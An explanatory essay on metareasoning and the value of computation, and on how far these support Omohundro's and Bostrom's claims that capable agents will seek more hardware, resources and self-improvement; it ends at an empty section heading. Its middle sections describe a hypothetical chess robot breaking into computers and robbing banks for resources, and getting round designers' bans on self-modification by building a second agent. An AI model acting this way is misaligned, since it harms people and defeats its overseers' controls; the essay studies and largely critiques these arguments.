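# From valuing computation to acquiring computing power and self-improvement

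## How an agent decides whether to keep thinking

Metareasoning is deciding what to think about, and for how long, before acting. Researchers in artificial intelligence, decision theory and psychology study it because an agent (anything that chooses actions based on what it wants, such as a person, firm, robot or program) can seldom work out the best action in the time it has. Metareasoning also underlies a much-discussed prediction about advanced machines. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, the latter in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), have argued that capable agents will tend to want more hardware and better minds, almost regardless of what else they want. The argument starts from the fact that more thinking often leads to a better choice. How far that fact supports the prediction depends on the value of further thinking.

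Chess illustrates the difficulty. The complete tree of possible games has about 10^120 branches. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated 200 million positions a second, and at that speed it would have needed more than 10^111 seconds to search the whole tree. The universe is less than 10^18 seconds old. Kasparov looked at about three positions a second, as Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations*, but he chose them very carefully and lost by only 3.5 to 2.5.

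Classical decision theory does not account for an agent's decision whether to keep thinking. Its perfectly rational agent always takes the action with the highest expected utility (the average worth of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities). Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, observe that no such agent exists outside trivial environments, because choosing takes computation and computation takes time. For example, a chess program can be guaranteed to find the right move eventually, but it may take 10^50 times too long.

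An agent's situation changes while it thinks. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin et al., 2015) describes a Mars rover planning its response to an approaching sandstorm. Planning longer improves the plan, but it drains the battery while the storm gets closer. *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018) opens with a chess player in a tournament, who gives up whatever a minute spent on this move would have been worth later in the game. *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints* (Horvitz, 1987) considers a physician who must delay a decision while an expert system works out its recommendation.

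### What a computation is worth

The method for weighing such costs against the benefit came from a related theory. In 1966 Ronald Howard showed how to calculate what a decision maker should pay for a piece of information. Two years later Matheson saw that computations could be valued in the same way, and the statistician I. J. Good independently proposed using that value to guide a chess program. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) recounts this history. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) turned the idea into a working method by treating each step of a search as a decision with its own utility.

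The *value of computation* is the expected improvement in a decision from a further piece of thinking, minus what that thinking costs. Tolpin and Shimony (2011), in *Rational Deployment of CSP Heuristics*, put Russell and Wefald's definition in symbols:

V(S) = Λ(S) − C(S)

Here S is a computation, C(S) is the loss from the time it takes, and Λ(S) is the expected gain. The gain is the difference in value between the action the agent would choose after the computation and the one it would have chosen without it, averaged over the computation's possible results. Both values are based on what the agent believes after the computation. Treating the loss from delay as a separate term is a simplification, because it assumes that the loss is the same whichever action follows. That may be false for a rover that might still have to drive for shelter.

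For example, suppose an agent rates move A at 60 points and move B at 50. Further analysis of B has a one in four chance of raising its rating to 80 and a three in four chance of lowering it to 40. If the rating rises, the agent switches to B and gains 20 points; otherwise it plays A, as it would have done without the analysis. The analysis is therefore worth a quarter of 20, or 5 points, before subtracting its cost. Now suppose the agent could analyse A instead, and the result would be either 55 or 65. Both ratings are above B's 50, so the agent would play A either way. This analysis has no benefit, and its net value is negative once its cost is subtracted.

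Russell (1990), in *Fine-Grained Decision-Theoretic Search Control*, used this property to prune a search. A position in the game tree is irrelevant if no change in its value could alter which move looks best, so a program can skip it. Russell's program played Othello against a standard search that looked six moves deep. It won six games and lost two while examining 76,371 positions to its opponent's 4,640,323. Eight games is a small sample, but a sixtyfold reduction is unlikely to be luck. Current language models often waste computation in this way. *Large Language Models Decide Early and Explain Later* (2026) estimates that about half of their written reasoning comes after the answer has stopped changing, and *Settle* (2026) describes a way to train them to stop sooner.

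### Computing or stopping

Thinking usually takes many steps, and the value of the next step depends on the results of the earlier ones. Hay and colleagues model this as what they call a *metalevel decision problem*. It is a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of a sequence of choices, each of which brings a reward and leads with some probability to a new state. The states are the agent's beliefs, or equivalently the results of its computations so far, rather than situations in the world, such as positions on a board, as they would be in an ordinary Markov decision process.

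In any state the agent can do one of two things. It can run one of the available computations, which costs a fixed amount c and moves it to a new state of belief, or it can stop. On stopping, it takes the action that now looks best and receives that action's expected utility. If it has run N computations by then, the total it can expect is

expected utility of the action chosen − c × N

and the best policy is the one that makes this total as large as possible on average. Decision quality and computing cost are in the same currency, so the agent needs no separate rule about how much thought a decision deserves.

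The stopping rule follows. Run the computation with the highest value; when none has a positive value, stop and act.

Suppose an agent thinks in blocks. Each block loses the agent 10 points, and successive blocks improve its decision by 50, 25, 12.5 and 6.25 points.

| Block | Improvement | Cost | Net gain from the block | Net total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50 | 10 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 25 | 10 | 15 | 55 |
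| 3 | 12.5 | 10 | 2.5 | 57.5 |
| 4 | 6.25 | 10 | −3.75 | 53.75 |

The agent uses three blocks and stops with a net 57.5 points. A fourth block would still improve the decision, but not by enough to justify using it, so an agent that kept thinking as long as it helped would end up worse off than one that stopped after three.

Hay and colleagues prove that the expected number of computations under the best policy is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example, if the improvements kept halving for ever and eventually led to perfect information, they would add 100 points in total, so the limit is ten blocks, and the agent stops well before reaching it.

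An agent may sometimes run far more simulations than the average, though. Suppose it must choose between an option that succeeds exactly half the time and one that succeeds either one time in three or two times in three. Success is worth 1, and the agent can simulate the uncertain option as often as it likes, but each simulation reduces its utility by a small amount c. Whenever the simulated successes and failures are equal in number, the agent is back to its initial beliefs and has the same reason to run another simulation. It eventually stops with probability one, but no fixed number of simulations is certain to be enough. If instead the uncertain option could have any success rate, with every rate equally likely, the agent would run at most 1/(4c) − 3 simulations, which is 22 when c is 0.01.

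### Looking one step ahead

In the example, the agent could decide about each block by looking at that block alone. This is called the *myopic* approximation. The agent values each computation as if it were the last one before acting, so it doesn't have to consider every sequence of computations that might follow. The approximation gives the right answer when returns diminish steadily, as they do in the table.

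The myopic approximation can go badly wrong where returns do not diminish. Suppose each block subtracts 10 from the agent's payoff, and the first block adds nothing while the second adds 50. A myopic agent considers only the first block and stops at zero, but an agent that looked two blocks ahead would finish with 30. Callaway and colleagues give the example of an official deciding which cities to evacuate before a tornado. One simulation may not be enough to show that a city is safe to leave alone, while two or three would be. Russell and Wefald showed that the approximation is untenable in general, though the Othello program they built on it still beat a standard search.

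Hay and colleagues prove that whenever the myopic rule calls for another computation, the best policy does too, so a myopic agent may stop too soon but never continues when it should have stopped. Callaway and colleagues compared the myopic rule with a learned rule that mixes the myopic value with the value of perfect information. In their task, a program gathers pieces of evidence, each of which reduces its score, and then predicts one of two outcomes, gaining a point if it is right and losing one if it is wrong. For every size of deduction at which the best policy gathered more than one piece of evidence, the learned rule scored between about 7 and 36 per cent higher than the myopic one.

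Calculating the exact value of a computation is itself a computation, and often a larger one than the problem it is supposed to help with. In *Definition and Complexity of Some Basic Metareasoning Problems*, Conitzer and Sandholm (2003) imagine a newspaper company that has a few hours before dawn to improve its delivery routes in three cities, and that knows exactly how much each amount of computing time would save in each city. With five hours, the most it can save is 2.5 units, for instance by spending three hours on the first city and two on the second. With six hours it can save 4, but only by dropping both of those cities and spending all six hours on the third. Conitzer and Sandholm prove that dividing up the time is in general NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest of the problems whose answers a computer can check quickly. The problem would be easy if returns diminished throughout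 in every city. In practice they often don't, because many algorithms have a set-up phase in which nothing improves, and others stall and then improve again after a change of method.

Lin and colleagues reach a result that seems more encouraging. For a broad class of planning problems, finding the best way to divide time between thinking and acting is at most polynomially harder than running the planner to the end, meaning that the extra work grows no faster than some fixed power of the planner's own. The two findings are compatible, since running the planner to the end may already take far too much computation. Lin and colleagues still call optimal metareasoning "utterly impractical". It takes appreciably more computation than the planning it is meant to reduce, so the agent must also decide how much metareasoning to do, then how much effort to spend on that decision, and so on without end.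 Setting up the problem may require running the planner until it finishes, by which time the agent has its answer. The proofs also assume that the agent knows in advance how its planner will progress. Any real agent therefore works with a rough estimate of the value of further thinking.

### Thinking more and owning the means to think

The agent described so far wants to think only because thinking helps with something else. Philosophers have long distinguished the value a thing has "for its own sake", in the words of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intrinsic vs. Extrinsic Value*, from the value it has because of other things. A similar distinction applies to what agents want, whether or not it is worth having. A *final goal* is something an agent wants for its own sake, and an *instrumental goal* is something it wants because it helps achieve another goal. Bostrom gives the example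 of an artificial agent whose only final goal is to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. This agent might not value survival for its own sake, but it would still have a reason to survive, because it can't count sand if it is destroyed.

Computation is nearly always instrumental in this sense. As Sezener puts it, computations have value only through the actions they alter, so for the sand-counter and most agents anyone has reason to think about, a computation that changes no action wastes electricity. Exceptions include another of Bostrom's imagined agents, which wants to calculate the digits of pi forever and so values the computation itself.

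In the metalevel problem, an agent can either run another computation or stop. It cannot order a second processor, so an agent can want to think more about a decision without wanting a bigger computer. Russell and Subramanian consider the agent's whole program rather than a single decision. They look for the program that does best on a given machine in a given environment, a property they call *bounded optimality*. Because a program is used for many decisions, effort put into its design can improve many of them. But the machine is still given, and the program must work within its *computing capacity*, the amount of computation an agent can perform with the hardware and time it has.

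Adding computing capacity differs from using another block of thought because capacity can be reused. The agent in the table uses up its three blocks on one decision and ends up with 57.5 points. A faster processor would still be there for later decisions, so its value depends on how many there are and how much each would gain. An agent with a thousand similar decisions ahead may do well to buy a processor that speeds up every later block, even if a fourth block isn't worth using today. But if the processor would arrive after the agent's last decision, the agent has no reason to buy it, even if every available block of thought is worth using.

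## The claim that agents will want more hardware and better minds

An agent with a thousand decisions to make has a reason to buy a faster processor, and Omohundro thinks almost every capable agent will be in a similar position. In *The nature of self-improving artificial intelligence* (2007), he asked whether anyone could be sure how a system would behave after redesigning itself many times. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), he answered that some of its behaviour is predictable: advanced systems of any design will tend to improve themselves and acquire resources, even if their goals look harmless.

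Omohundro's usual example is a robot that plays chess. He presented it in a ten-minute talk at a conference in Memphis in March 2008, and published the transcript as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009). Another speaker, Ron Arkin, had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might wish he were discussing chess machines. Omohundro replied that even a chess machine could do harm.

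### The chess robot

The fullest version is in *Rational agents have universal drives* (Omohundro, 2013), which gives the robot a utility function (a numerical measure of how much the robot values each outcome) that rewards winning as many games as possible against good players. The function doesn't refer to computers, money or the robot itself.

The robot needs computing power to search for good moves and would benefit from money for chess books and tutors, so it adopts getting more of both as subgoals. Since only chess counts in its utility function, it has no objection to breaking into computers or robbing banks to get them. It also prefers to get resources early, so that it can use them for longer and keep rivals from getting them first.

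The robot has a similar reason to improve its search algorithm, since a more efficient search finds better moves on the same hardware. The robot has to discover and install the improvement only once, and it benefits for as long as it runs, which Omohundro described in Memphis as "better performance forever".

Eventually the robot would redesign itself completely. It would first need an accurate model of its own design and an explicit statement of its goal, because a careless change could leave it permanently pursuing something other than chess. Omohundro expects such systems to deliberate carefully before modifying themselves. The value of computation also justifies this care, since a mistake in the redesign would make every later decision worse.

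An agent that acquires more hardware may also gain from a redesign that would have been useless on its old machine. Since the best action usually takes too much computation to work out exactly, Omohundro, in *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* (2013), considers systems that come as close to the ideal as their computing resources allow, an idea much like Russell and Subramanian's bounded optimality. The best design changes as those resources grow. A system with very few does best with fixed responses to stimuli, while one with more has enough computing power to learn.

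But the robot must weigh computing power against its other needs. Under what Omohundro calls the resource balance principle, an agent shifts resources between its parts until an extra unit would add the same expected utility in any of them. If a chess tutor would add more wins than a processor at the same price, the robot will hire the tutor.

Omohundro thinks it would be hopeless for designers to forbid a sufficiently intelligent system from improving itself. If they denied the robot access to its own code, it would treat the barrier as another problem to solve. If they gave it a revulsion against changing that code, it might build a second agent to do the computations it could not do itself, or add a new layer of software and modify that instead. This argument assumes that the improvement is worth the trouble of getting around the barrier. A robot that expected a better algorithm to win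 it only a few more chess games might not try.

Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced each part of the argument to a conditional. If a robot's goal is to play good chess and more resources would help, it should try to get more resources. If better algorithms would help, it should try to improve its algorithms. He reports that his nine-year-old nephew had no trouble with this kind of reasoning, but that audience members had stood up red in the face and shouted that economics doesn't describe intelligence. The conditionals are hard to fault, but much of the argument now depends on whether their "if" clauses are true, and neither conditional mentions what it would take to get the resources or improve the algorithms.

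Omohundro applies the same logic to anything trying to accomplish something, including committees, companies, insect hives and bacteria. He excludes a few goals that he calls "perverse", such as turning oneself off, and considers them irrelevant to most real systems.

### What Omohundro means by a drive

Omohundro calls these tendencies drives because they "will be present unless explicitly counteracted". The chess robot's designers might counteract them by adding terms to its utility function that give weight to other people's interests. A society could also counteract them. In a talk in November 2007, Omohundro said that even an agent with no moral sense would behave properly if the people around it reliably punished bad behaviour severely enough to outweigh what the agent hoped to gain from it.

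Bostrom credits Omohundro with pioneering the subject but objects to the word "drive". A person feels a psychological drive such as hunger and can sometimes resist it by willpower, but an instrumental goal need not be like that. For example, nobody would say that people have a drive to file tax returns, but most people in modern societies have good reason to file one, because not filing causes trouble that would get in the way of nearly everything else they want.

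Omohundro's derivation doesn't depend on the psychological meaning of "drive". His robot looks for computers because it has worked out that they would help it win, and it would no longer want them if they stopped helping. But his definition is misleading in another way, because "unless explicitly counteracted" suggests that the tendency will be there if nobody has done anything to oppose it. A robot might also have no reason to buy a processor if processors are expensive or if it has only one game left to play.

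### Bostrom's version

Bostrom starts from the problem of predicting what a superintelligence, an agent that reasons far better than any human, would do. He holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, a claim he calls the orthogonality thesis. Prediction may therefore seem impossible, since a superintelligence might want something as strange as counting grains of sand.

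Bostrom suggests three ways to predict an agent's behavior. If the designers succeed in giving the agent a particular goal, an observer can expect it to pursue that goal. If they copy the agent from a human brain, it may inherit human motives. If the observer knows almost nothing about the agent's goal, it may be enough to ask what would help with nearly any goal.

The last approach leads to the *instrumental convergence thesis*. It holds that some instrumental goals would make an agent more likely to achieve its final goal, across a wide range of final goals and situations, and that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue them. This inference is open to dispute, since a thing can be useful without being worth pursuing. Bostrom warns that the thesis predicts goals but not particular actions, since a superintelligence might pursue those goals in ways that no human would think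 of.

He names five such goals. Two of them, survival and keeping one's present final goals, are about not losing what the agent already has. The other three are about gaining something:

- **Cognitive enhancement.** Better reasoning tends to improve an agent's decisions, and better decisions make it more likely to achieve its final goals. Bostrom makes his strongest claim here for an agent with a fairly unbounded goal that is in a position to become the first superintelligence. Such an agent might be able to shape the whole future, so it would place a very high value on improving its mind.
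- **Technological perfection.** This means finding more efficient ways to turn a given set of inputs into results the agent values. Bostrom's first example is a software agent that wants better algorithms so that its mind will run faster on the hardware it has.
- **Resource acquisition.** Extra computing resources could let a superintelligence run faster and for longer. Even an agent that cared only about what happened on its home planet could use matter from elsewhere to build computers, and use those computers to work out how to manage the planet better.

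Hardware and algorithms thus fall under different headings, as they do in Omohundro's 2013 text.

| What the agent gains | Omohundro's heading | Bostrom's heading |
|---|---|---|
| More computers, or money to buy them | Resource acquisition | Resource acquisition |
| A more efficient search algorithm | Efficiency | Technological perfection |
| A better overall design for reasoning | Self-improvement | Cognitive enhancement |

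The headings overlap, because a faster algorithm or a bigger computer also improves decisions. In a broader sense, *cognitive enhancement* is any lasting improvement in an agent's ability to reason, learn or decide, whether from new hardware, code or design. *Self-improvement* is cognitive enhancement that an agent achieves by changing its own hardware, code or design.

It is useful to distinguish hardware from algorithms. A better algorithm gets more out of the computing capacity an agent already has, and the agent may be able to write one without taking anything from anyone, whereas a new processor adds capacity but may belong to someone else. An agent could have good reason to want a better algorithm and no reason to want another processor, so the fact that a program rewrites its own code does not by itself show that it wants more hardware.

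Bostrom attaches qualifications to all three goals. They concern what the agent wants, the situation it is in and what the improvement would cost.

### The inference in seven premises

Neither author sets the argument out as a list, but the conclusion that a particular agent will try to get more hardware or a better mind needs something like the following:

1. Better decisions serve the agent's final goal.
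2. More computing capacity, or a better mind, would improve its decisions beyond what it can manage now.
3. Enough later decisions will benefit.
4. When those decisions come, the goal will still reward doing better.
5. The improvement will yield more than it costs, and more than anything else the agent could do with the same resources.
6. The improved agent will keep the same goal.
7. The agent recognises all this and acts on it.

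The agent from the earlier example, which thinks in blocks, loses 10 points for each block and stops after three with a net 57.5. Suppose a new processor would halve the loss per block. The agent would then use four blocks, which would improve its decision by 93.75 points and subtract 20, leaving a net 73.75. The processor would therefore be worth the difference, 16.25 points per decision.

If the processor costs 1,000 points, the agent needs at least 62 such decisions to gain from buying it. If its goal will be fully achieved after 40, it would lose 350 points by buying. Even with a thousand decisions to come, it shouldn't buy if it could gain more by spending the 1,000 points on something else, or if installing the processor would probably corrupt its goal. If it has never occurred to the agent that it could own a different processor, it won't buy one even when it would gain by doing so.

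The table shows how far each author argues for these premises and how many of the premises follow from an agent valuing computation alone.

| Premise | Omohundro | Bostrom | Valuing computation alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Better decisions serve the goal | States it | States it | Supplies it |
| 2. More capacity would improve decisions | States it as usually true | States it as a tendency | Supplies it for some decisions |
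| 3. Enough later decisions will benefit | States that benefits last; assumes a long life | Assumes it | Does not supply it |
| 4. The goal will still reward doing better | Assumes it, apart from "perverse" goals | States it for a wide range of goals | Does not supply it |
| 5. The improvement is worth its cost and beats the alternatives | States it for self-modification; assumes it for hardware | States it as a condition | Does not supply it |
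| 6. The improved agent keeps its goal | States that it will try; assumes success | States that it has reason to try; assumes success | Does not supply it |
| 7. The agent recognises this and acts | States it for sufficiently advanced systems | States that intelligence makes it likelier | Does not supply it |

Valuing computation links better decisions to the agent's goal because it measures the benefit of thinking in expected utility, which reflects what the agent wants. Whether more capacity would help depends on why the agent stopped thinking. The agent in the example stopped because running a fourth block would have lost more expected utility than it gained, so reducing that loss would help it. Another agent might stop because no further analysis could change its choice, and a faster processor would not improve that decision.

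Omohundro's case for a long future and an insatiable goal rests largely on his example of a robot that wants to win as many games as possible. The robot never has enough wins, and he sets no date on which it will stop playing. If it wanted only to win one tournament next Saturday, it might still want a faster computer by Friday, but it would have little use for research that took a year to produce better search algorithms. Bostrom supposes that the agent's goal extends some way into the future when he introduces self-preservation, but does not repeat the supposition when he discusses cognitive enhancement. He does argue that even an agent with a limited goal, such as having exactly 32 paperclips, might go on acquiring resources to check its work.

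The two also treat drawbacks differently. Omohundro moves from the usefulness of money to bank robbery without estimating the robot's chance of getting caught, or the games it would miss while planning the crime. His remarks on punishment show he accepts that large enough drawbacks would deter the robot. Bostrom includes drawbacks from the start, counting the resources an agent needs to obtain a new technology, learn to use it, and integrate it with its existing ones.

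Both authors argue that an agent has reason to protect its goal, but an agent that wants to keep its goal through a redesign may not be able to. Bostrom notes that enhancement could easily corrupt the values of a mind copied from a human brain.

Bostrom's and Omohundro's definitions partly answer whether an agent will recognise that a better computer would help it and then act on that. Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean roughly skill at prediction, planning and working out means to ends, so a more intelligent agent is by definition better at spotting useful instrumental goals. Omohundro's intelligent system takes whichever actions are most likely to accomplish its goal, so it buys a processor once it recognises that doing so is one of them. Many real programs, and most people, choose less consistently and might see the advantage of a better computer without acting on it.

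## When extra computing capacity improves a decision

Whether more computing capacity would improve an agent's decisions is easy to confuse with whether thinking has already improved them. The agent that thinks in blocks gained a net 57.5 points from three blocks, so that thinking was well worth doing, but it keeps those points whether or not it buys another processor. How much it should pay for one depends on the thinking it would do next.

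The *marginal value of capacity* is what one more unit of computing capacity would add. For a single decision, suppose the agent's machine has room for k blocks before the agent must act, and the agent may stop sooner. The best net total it can reach is

N(k) = the largest value of (improvement from n blocks − 10 × n), for n from 0 to k

and room for one more block is worth N(k + 1) − N(k).

| Room for | Blocks the agent uses | Net total | Value of room for one more |
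|---|---|---|---|
| 0 blocks | 0 | 0 | 40 |
| 1 block | 1 | 40 | 15 |
| 2 blocks | 2 | 55 | 2.5 |
| 3 blocks | 3 | 57.5 | 0 |
| 4 blocks | 3 | 57.5 | 0 |

An agent with room for two blocks would give up as many as 2.5 points to have room for a third, but an agent with room for three would give up nothing for a fourth, even though it has gained more from thinking than the first agent.

### Why the agent stopped

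The agent with the two-block machine stops because the machine can't run a third block. On a ten-block machine, the same agent would stop after three blocks, because each block loses it 10 points and the fourth would gain it less than that. Doubling that machine's capacity to twenty blocks would not help the agent if each block still lost it 10 points.

A chip or an algorithm that halves the loss per block is worth 16.25 points to this agent, but very little of that comes from thinking more. The agent saves 5 points on each of the three blocks it would have run anyway, which makes 15. The fourth block, now worth running, adds 6.25 and loses 5, which makes the other 1.25. Larger cuts in cost follow the same pattern, provided the machine has room for the extra blocks:

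| Loss per block | Blocks used | Net total | Gain from the cut in cost | Part of the gain saved on the first three blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 3 | 57.5 | – | – |
| 5 | 4 | 73.75 | 16.25 | 15 |
| 1 | 6 | 92.4 | 34.9 | 27 |
| 0 | no limit | 100 | 42.5 | 30 |

Each block improves the decision half as much as the one before, so halving the loss per block leads the agent to compute just one more block, and cutting it to a tenth only doubles the amount of computation. Perfect information is worth 100 points here and the agent already nets 57.5, so even the fastest computer could add at most 42.5 points to this decision. Hay and colleagues proved a limit on the expected number of computations, which also limits the useful size of the machine. Halving the loss per block raises that limit from ten blocks to twenty.

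Reducing the loss from each block of computation can also make extra hardware worth having. When each block loses an agent 10 points, an agent with room for three gains nothing from room for a fourth. If a better algorithm halves that loss, room for a fourth becomes worth 1.25 points. For an agent with room for only two blocks, the same improvement raises the value of room for a third from 2.5 points to 7.5. An agent that improves its own software may therefore want a processor that it had no reason to want before.

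None of this helps an agent that already knows which action is best, such as a chess player who has worked out a forced mate. An agent that has found the best action but isn't sure of it can still expect to gain from more analysis. The agent choosing between moves A and B expected to gain from analysing B, even though there was a three in four chance that the analysis would only confirm that A was better.

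### Electricity and delay

A second processor can count as more hardware or as a reduction in the burden of computation, depending on what the agent loses by thinking. For the physician in Horvitz's *Reasoning About Beliefs and Actions Under Computational Resource Constraints*, the drawbacks of using an expert system include both the delay and the difficulty of following the system's reasoning.

If the 10 points lost per block are the price of electricity, and a second processor uses as much electricity per block as the first, an agent that stopped after three blocks gains nothing from adding it. If the 10 points are instead the harm done by waiting, and two processors can run two blocks in the time one used to take, the agent loses 10 points per pair of blocks. The first pair improves the decision by 75 points and the second by 18.75, and a third isn't worth the wait. The agent ends up with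 73.75 points, which is 16.25 more than with one processor and the same as if the loss per block had been halved. Real work seldom divides so neatly between processors, so the gain would usually be smaller. A second processor also won't help if the physician's difficulty is in understanding the recommendation.

*Estimating the Value of Computation in Flexible Information Refinement* (2013) illustrates the general case with a graph of three curves: the decision's value before subtracting the cost of computing, that cost, and the difference between them. The agent should stop computing when the difference peaks. Room for more computation only extends the graph to the right, which doesn't help an agent that has already reached the peak. Reducing the cost of each computation lowers the cost curve, which raises the peak and may move it.

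### Omohundro's resource-utility curve

Omohundro's *Rational Artificial Intelligence for the Greater Good* (2012), a book chapter released through his company, Self-Aware Systems, plots utility against computing resources for an agent's whole design instead of for one decision. He calls the agents on this curve rationally shaped systems. He imagines a designer with unlimited computing power who has to build a machine with very little. The designer considers every machine within the limit, calculates the expected utility each would produce, and picks the best. Each candidate has a finite number of internal states. What it senses moves it from one state to another, and its state determines what it does. Omohundro counts evolution and human engineers as designers in this sense, and a self-improving system as its own designer.

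With almost no computing power, the best machine always does the same thing. Suppose an agent moves along a line with food at the left end and an electric shock at the right. It should keep moving left, and a bigger computer couldn't improve on that. If the food is in the middle of a grid, the agent has to respond to its own position, but it needs no memory. Omohundro (2011) put the gut bacterium *E. coli* at this level in the slides *minds making minds*. If the agent must choose between two levers that pay out at unknown rates, it has to learn by trying both and then settling on the one that seems better. With still more computing power, the best machine is one that builds models of the world, then one that reasons about its own reasoning, then one that redesigns itself, and finally one that always takes the best action.

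Omohundro measures a task's complexity by the smallest amount of computing power that lets an agent always act optimally. Computing power beyond that amount doesn't increase utility. Below it, he argues, utility can't fall as computing power grows, because an agent can leave spare resources unused. Utility is also usually a concave function of computing power, so each addition helps less than the one before. The first additions let a machine capture the broad structure of its environment, and later ones add only subtleties.

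A designer should therefore add computing power until the slope of the curve equals the utility given up for another unit. In the running example, if room for each block meant giving up 5 points, the agent would buy room for two blocks but not for the third, which is worth only 2.5. Omohundro uses this rule to explain why small-brained animals persist alongside large-brained ones. In a simple enough niche, an insect may be a better use of resources than a mammal. The slides include graphs for a simple and a complex environment, each with a line for the cost of resources.

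Omohundro's own account therefore limits the drive to acquire computing power. He derives the drives from the fact that utility never falls as resources grow, but utility may stay flat, and where it does, an agent has no reason to acquire more. Where utility rises, the agent has a reason only while the gain from extra resources exceeds their price. A limited AI could therefore reach a point where it has no need to improve itself, although Omohundro states in the slides that every limited AI will want to, whereas fully rational systems "have no need". If the AI is rationally shaped, it already runs the best program for its resources, so rewriting its code would not help, and once the gain from more hardware only equals the price, buying more would not help either. Real systems don't run the best program for their resources, so they may have plenty to gain from better software. Omohundro conjectures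 that self-improving systems will converge on good approximations to the best design for their resources, and as they do, they will have less reason to improve their software.

He nevertheless thinks the drives apply to limited agents almost as strongly as to fully rational ones, because nearly every goal takes computation or physical action, and both use space, time, matter and energy. Even insects that act by fixed responses are expert at avoiding predators. In *Autonomous systems will be approximately rational* he adds that weaker systems will be driven to increase their resources and improve themselves until they can act on their motives. The insects are better evidence of self-protection than of a drive for computing power, since evolution has left them with small brains and no tendency to enlarge them.

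A stronger point in Omohundro's favour is that the curve usually flattens only at very large amounts of computing power. He calculates that finding the best action by brute force takes on the order of N × S^N × A^N steps, where N is the number of time steps, S the number of possible sensations and A the number of possible actions. With ten sensations and ten actions, that is 10^21 steps for a task lasting ten time steps and 2 × 10^41 for one lasting twenty. No real machine could do the second calculation, so an agent in a complex environment nearly always lacks the computing power to find some better decision. Even so, the gains from more computing power can become very small long before they reach zero, and an agent that has to pay for hardware will stop buying it while some small gains remain.

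### When spare capacity does harm

The argument that utility can't fall depends on the agent knowing when to leave spare capacity unused. In *When More Thinking Hurts*, Zhou, Ling and colleagues (2026) tested language models that had to use all the capacity they were given. They gave 60 problems from the AIME mathematics competition to two open models with 32 billion parameters each, both far weaker than today's best, and set reasoning limits between 500 and 16,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one). If a model tried to finish early, they inserted the word "Wait" to keep it going, and they cut it off when it reached the limit.

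The better model, R1-32B, solved 28.2 per cent of the problems with 500 tokens, 46.5 per cent with 4,000 and 53.8 per cent with 8,000. Accuracy then rose to 55.8 per cent at 12,000 and fell to 54.9 per cent at 16,000. The rise is roughly concave, as Omohundro expected. The fall is only about half a problem out of 60, but on 198 science questions the same model lost 2.5 percentage points, or about five questions, between 10,000 and 16,000 tokens. On one AIME problem, it had the right answer, 220, at 4,000 tokens, but by 8,000 it had incorrectly corrected for overcounting and changed the answer to 198.

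Forcing a model to continue removes the choice that Omohundro relies on, so Zhou and colleagues also examined 312 runs in which R1-32B went past 8,000 tokens without being forced. Accuracy was 52.1 per cent in runs of 8,000 to 10,000 tokens and 47.3 per cent in runs of 12,000 to 16,000. This difference is weak evidence that the extra reasoning did harm. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) reports that models write more on harder problems, so the longest runs would contain more wrong answers anyway. Better evidence of harm is that, beyond 10,000 tokens, the unforced runs switched from a right answer to a wrong one 1.31 times as often as the reverse.

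For a system like this, extra capacity may have a negative value, and learning when to stop may be worth more than a faster chip. The best stopping point also varies with the difficulty of the problem. On a separate set of mathematics problems graded by difficulty, R1-32B did best with about 1,000 tokens on the easiest and 7,500 on the hardest. A machine with room for 4,000 tokens would have too little capacity for the hardest problems and four times as much as it needs for the easiest.

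### Problems with a threshold

Concavity can also fail at the low end of the curve, where an agent has too little capacity for thinking to improve its decision. In the earlier case where the first block adds nothing and the second adds 50, an agent with room for one block does no thinking, but room for a second would be worth 30 points to it. This agent has gained nothing from thinking but would gain a lot from more capacity, the reverse of the agent that stopped after three blocks. Callaway and colleagues define a computation's value to include the best continuation from it, so by their definition the first block is worth −10 on the smaller machine and 30 on the larger one.

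Tolpin and Shimony (2009), in *Semi-Myopic Sensing Plans for Value Optimization*, give an example with noisy measurements. An agent must choose between an item certainly worth 0.5 and another worth 1 if its hidden quality is high enough and 0 otherwise. The agent thinks there is about a 16 per cent chance that the quality is high enough. It can measure the quality, but so inaccurately that a single measurement would rarely change its choice. Each measurement also reduces the agent's payoff, by an amount set so that two measurements exactly break even. One measurement gives a net loss, while three give a net gain. An agent with capacity for only one would therefore gain nothing from capacity for a second, and might conclude that it needed no more, although capacity for two more would help. Tolpin and Shimony point out that diminishing returns hold only from some point onwards. Before then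 returns can rise as well as fall, which they say is not uncommon in sensing and planning.

The economists Roy Radner and Joseph Stiglitz gave a more general reason in 1984. When an agent has a limited number of options, each is usually the best over a range of beliefs. A little information shifts the agent's beliefs a little, normally within the same range, so the agent makes the same choice and the information is worth nothing.

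Whitmeyer (2024), in *Call the Dentist! A (Con-)Cavity in the Value of Information*, replies that this depends on what counts as a small amount of information. If information is measured by how far it moves the agent's beliefs on average, a small amount could be a small chance of a decisive message rather than a vague message that is certain to arrive. Whitmeyer proves that when the agent gets the most useful information of each quantity, the value of information is concave and even the first small amount is worth something. The value is almost never concave when the agent gets the least useful information of each quantity.

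The proof relies on mixing. An agent that can have either a small or a large quantity of information can also have a chance of each, and so get the average of their values. Computation allows this only in part. An agent with two decisions and room for two blocks can gain 30 points by using both on the same decision, whereas using one on each would lose 20. But an agent with one decision and a machine with room for only one block can't use a coin toss to get a chance of running two.

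Some thresholds come from the algorithm rather than the problem. The chess program that Russell and Subramanian describe may be 10^50 times too slow, so on a computer a billion times faster it would still be 10^41 times too slow. If the program gives no answer until it finishes, the faster computer doesn't help. Horvitz therefore recommended methods that refine an answer gradually, so that whatever time is available improves it somewhat. An agent below such a threshold may gain more from switching to one of these methods than from any processor it could realistically get.

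### Enhancements that change no decision

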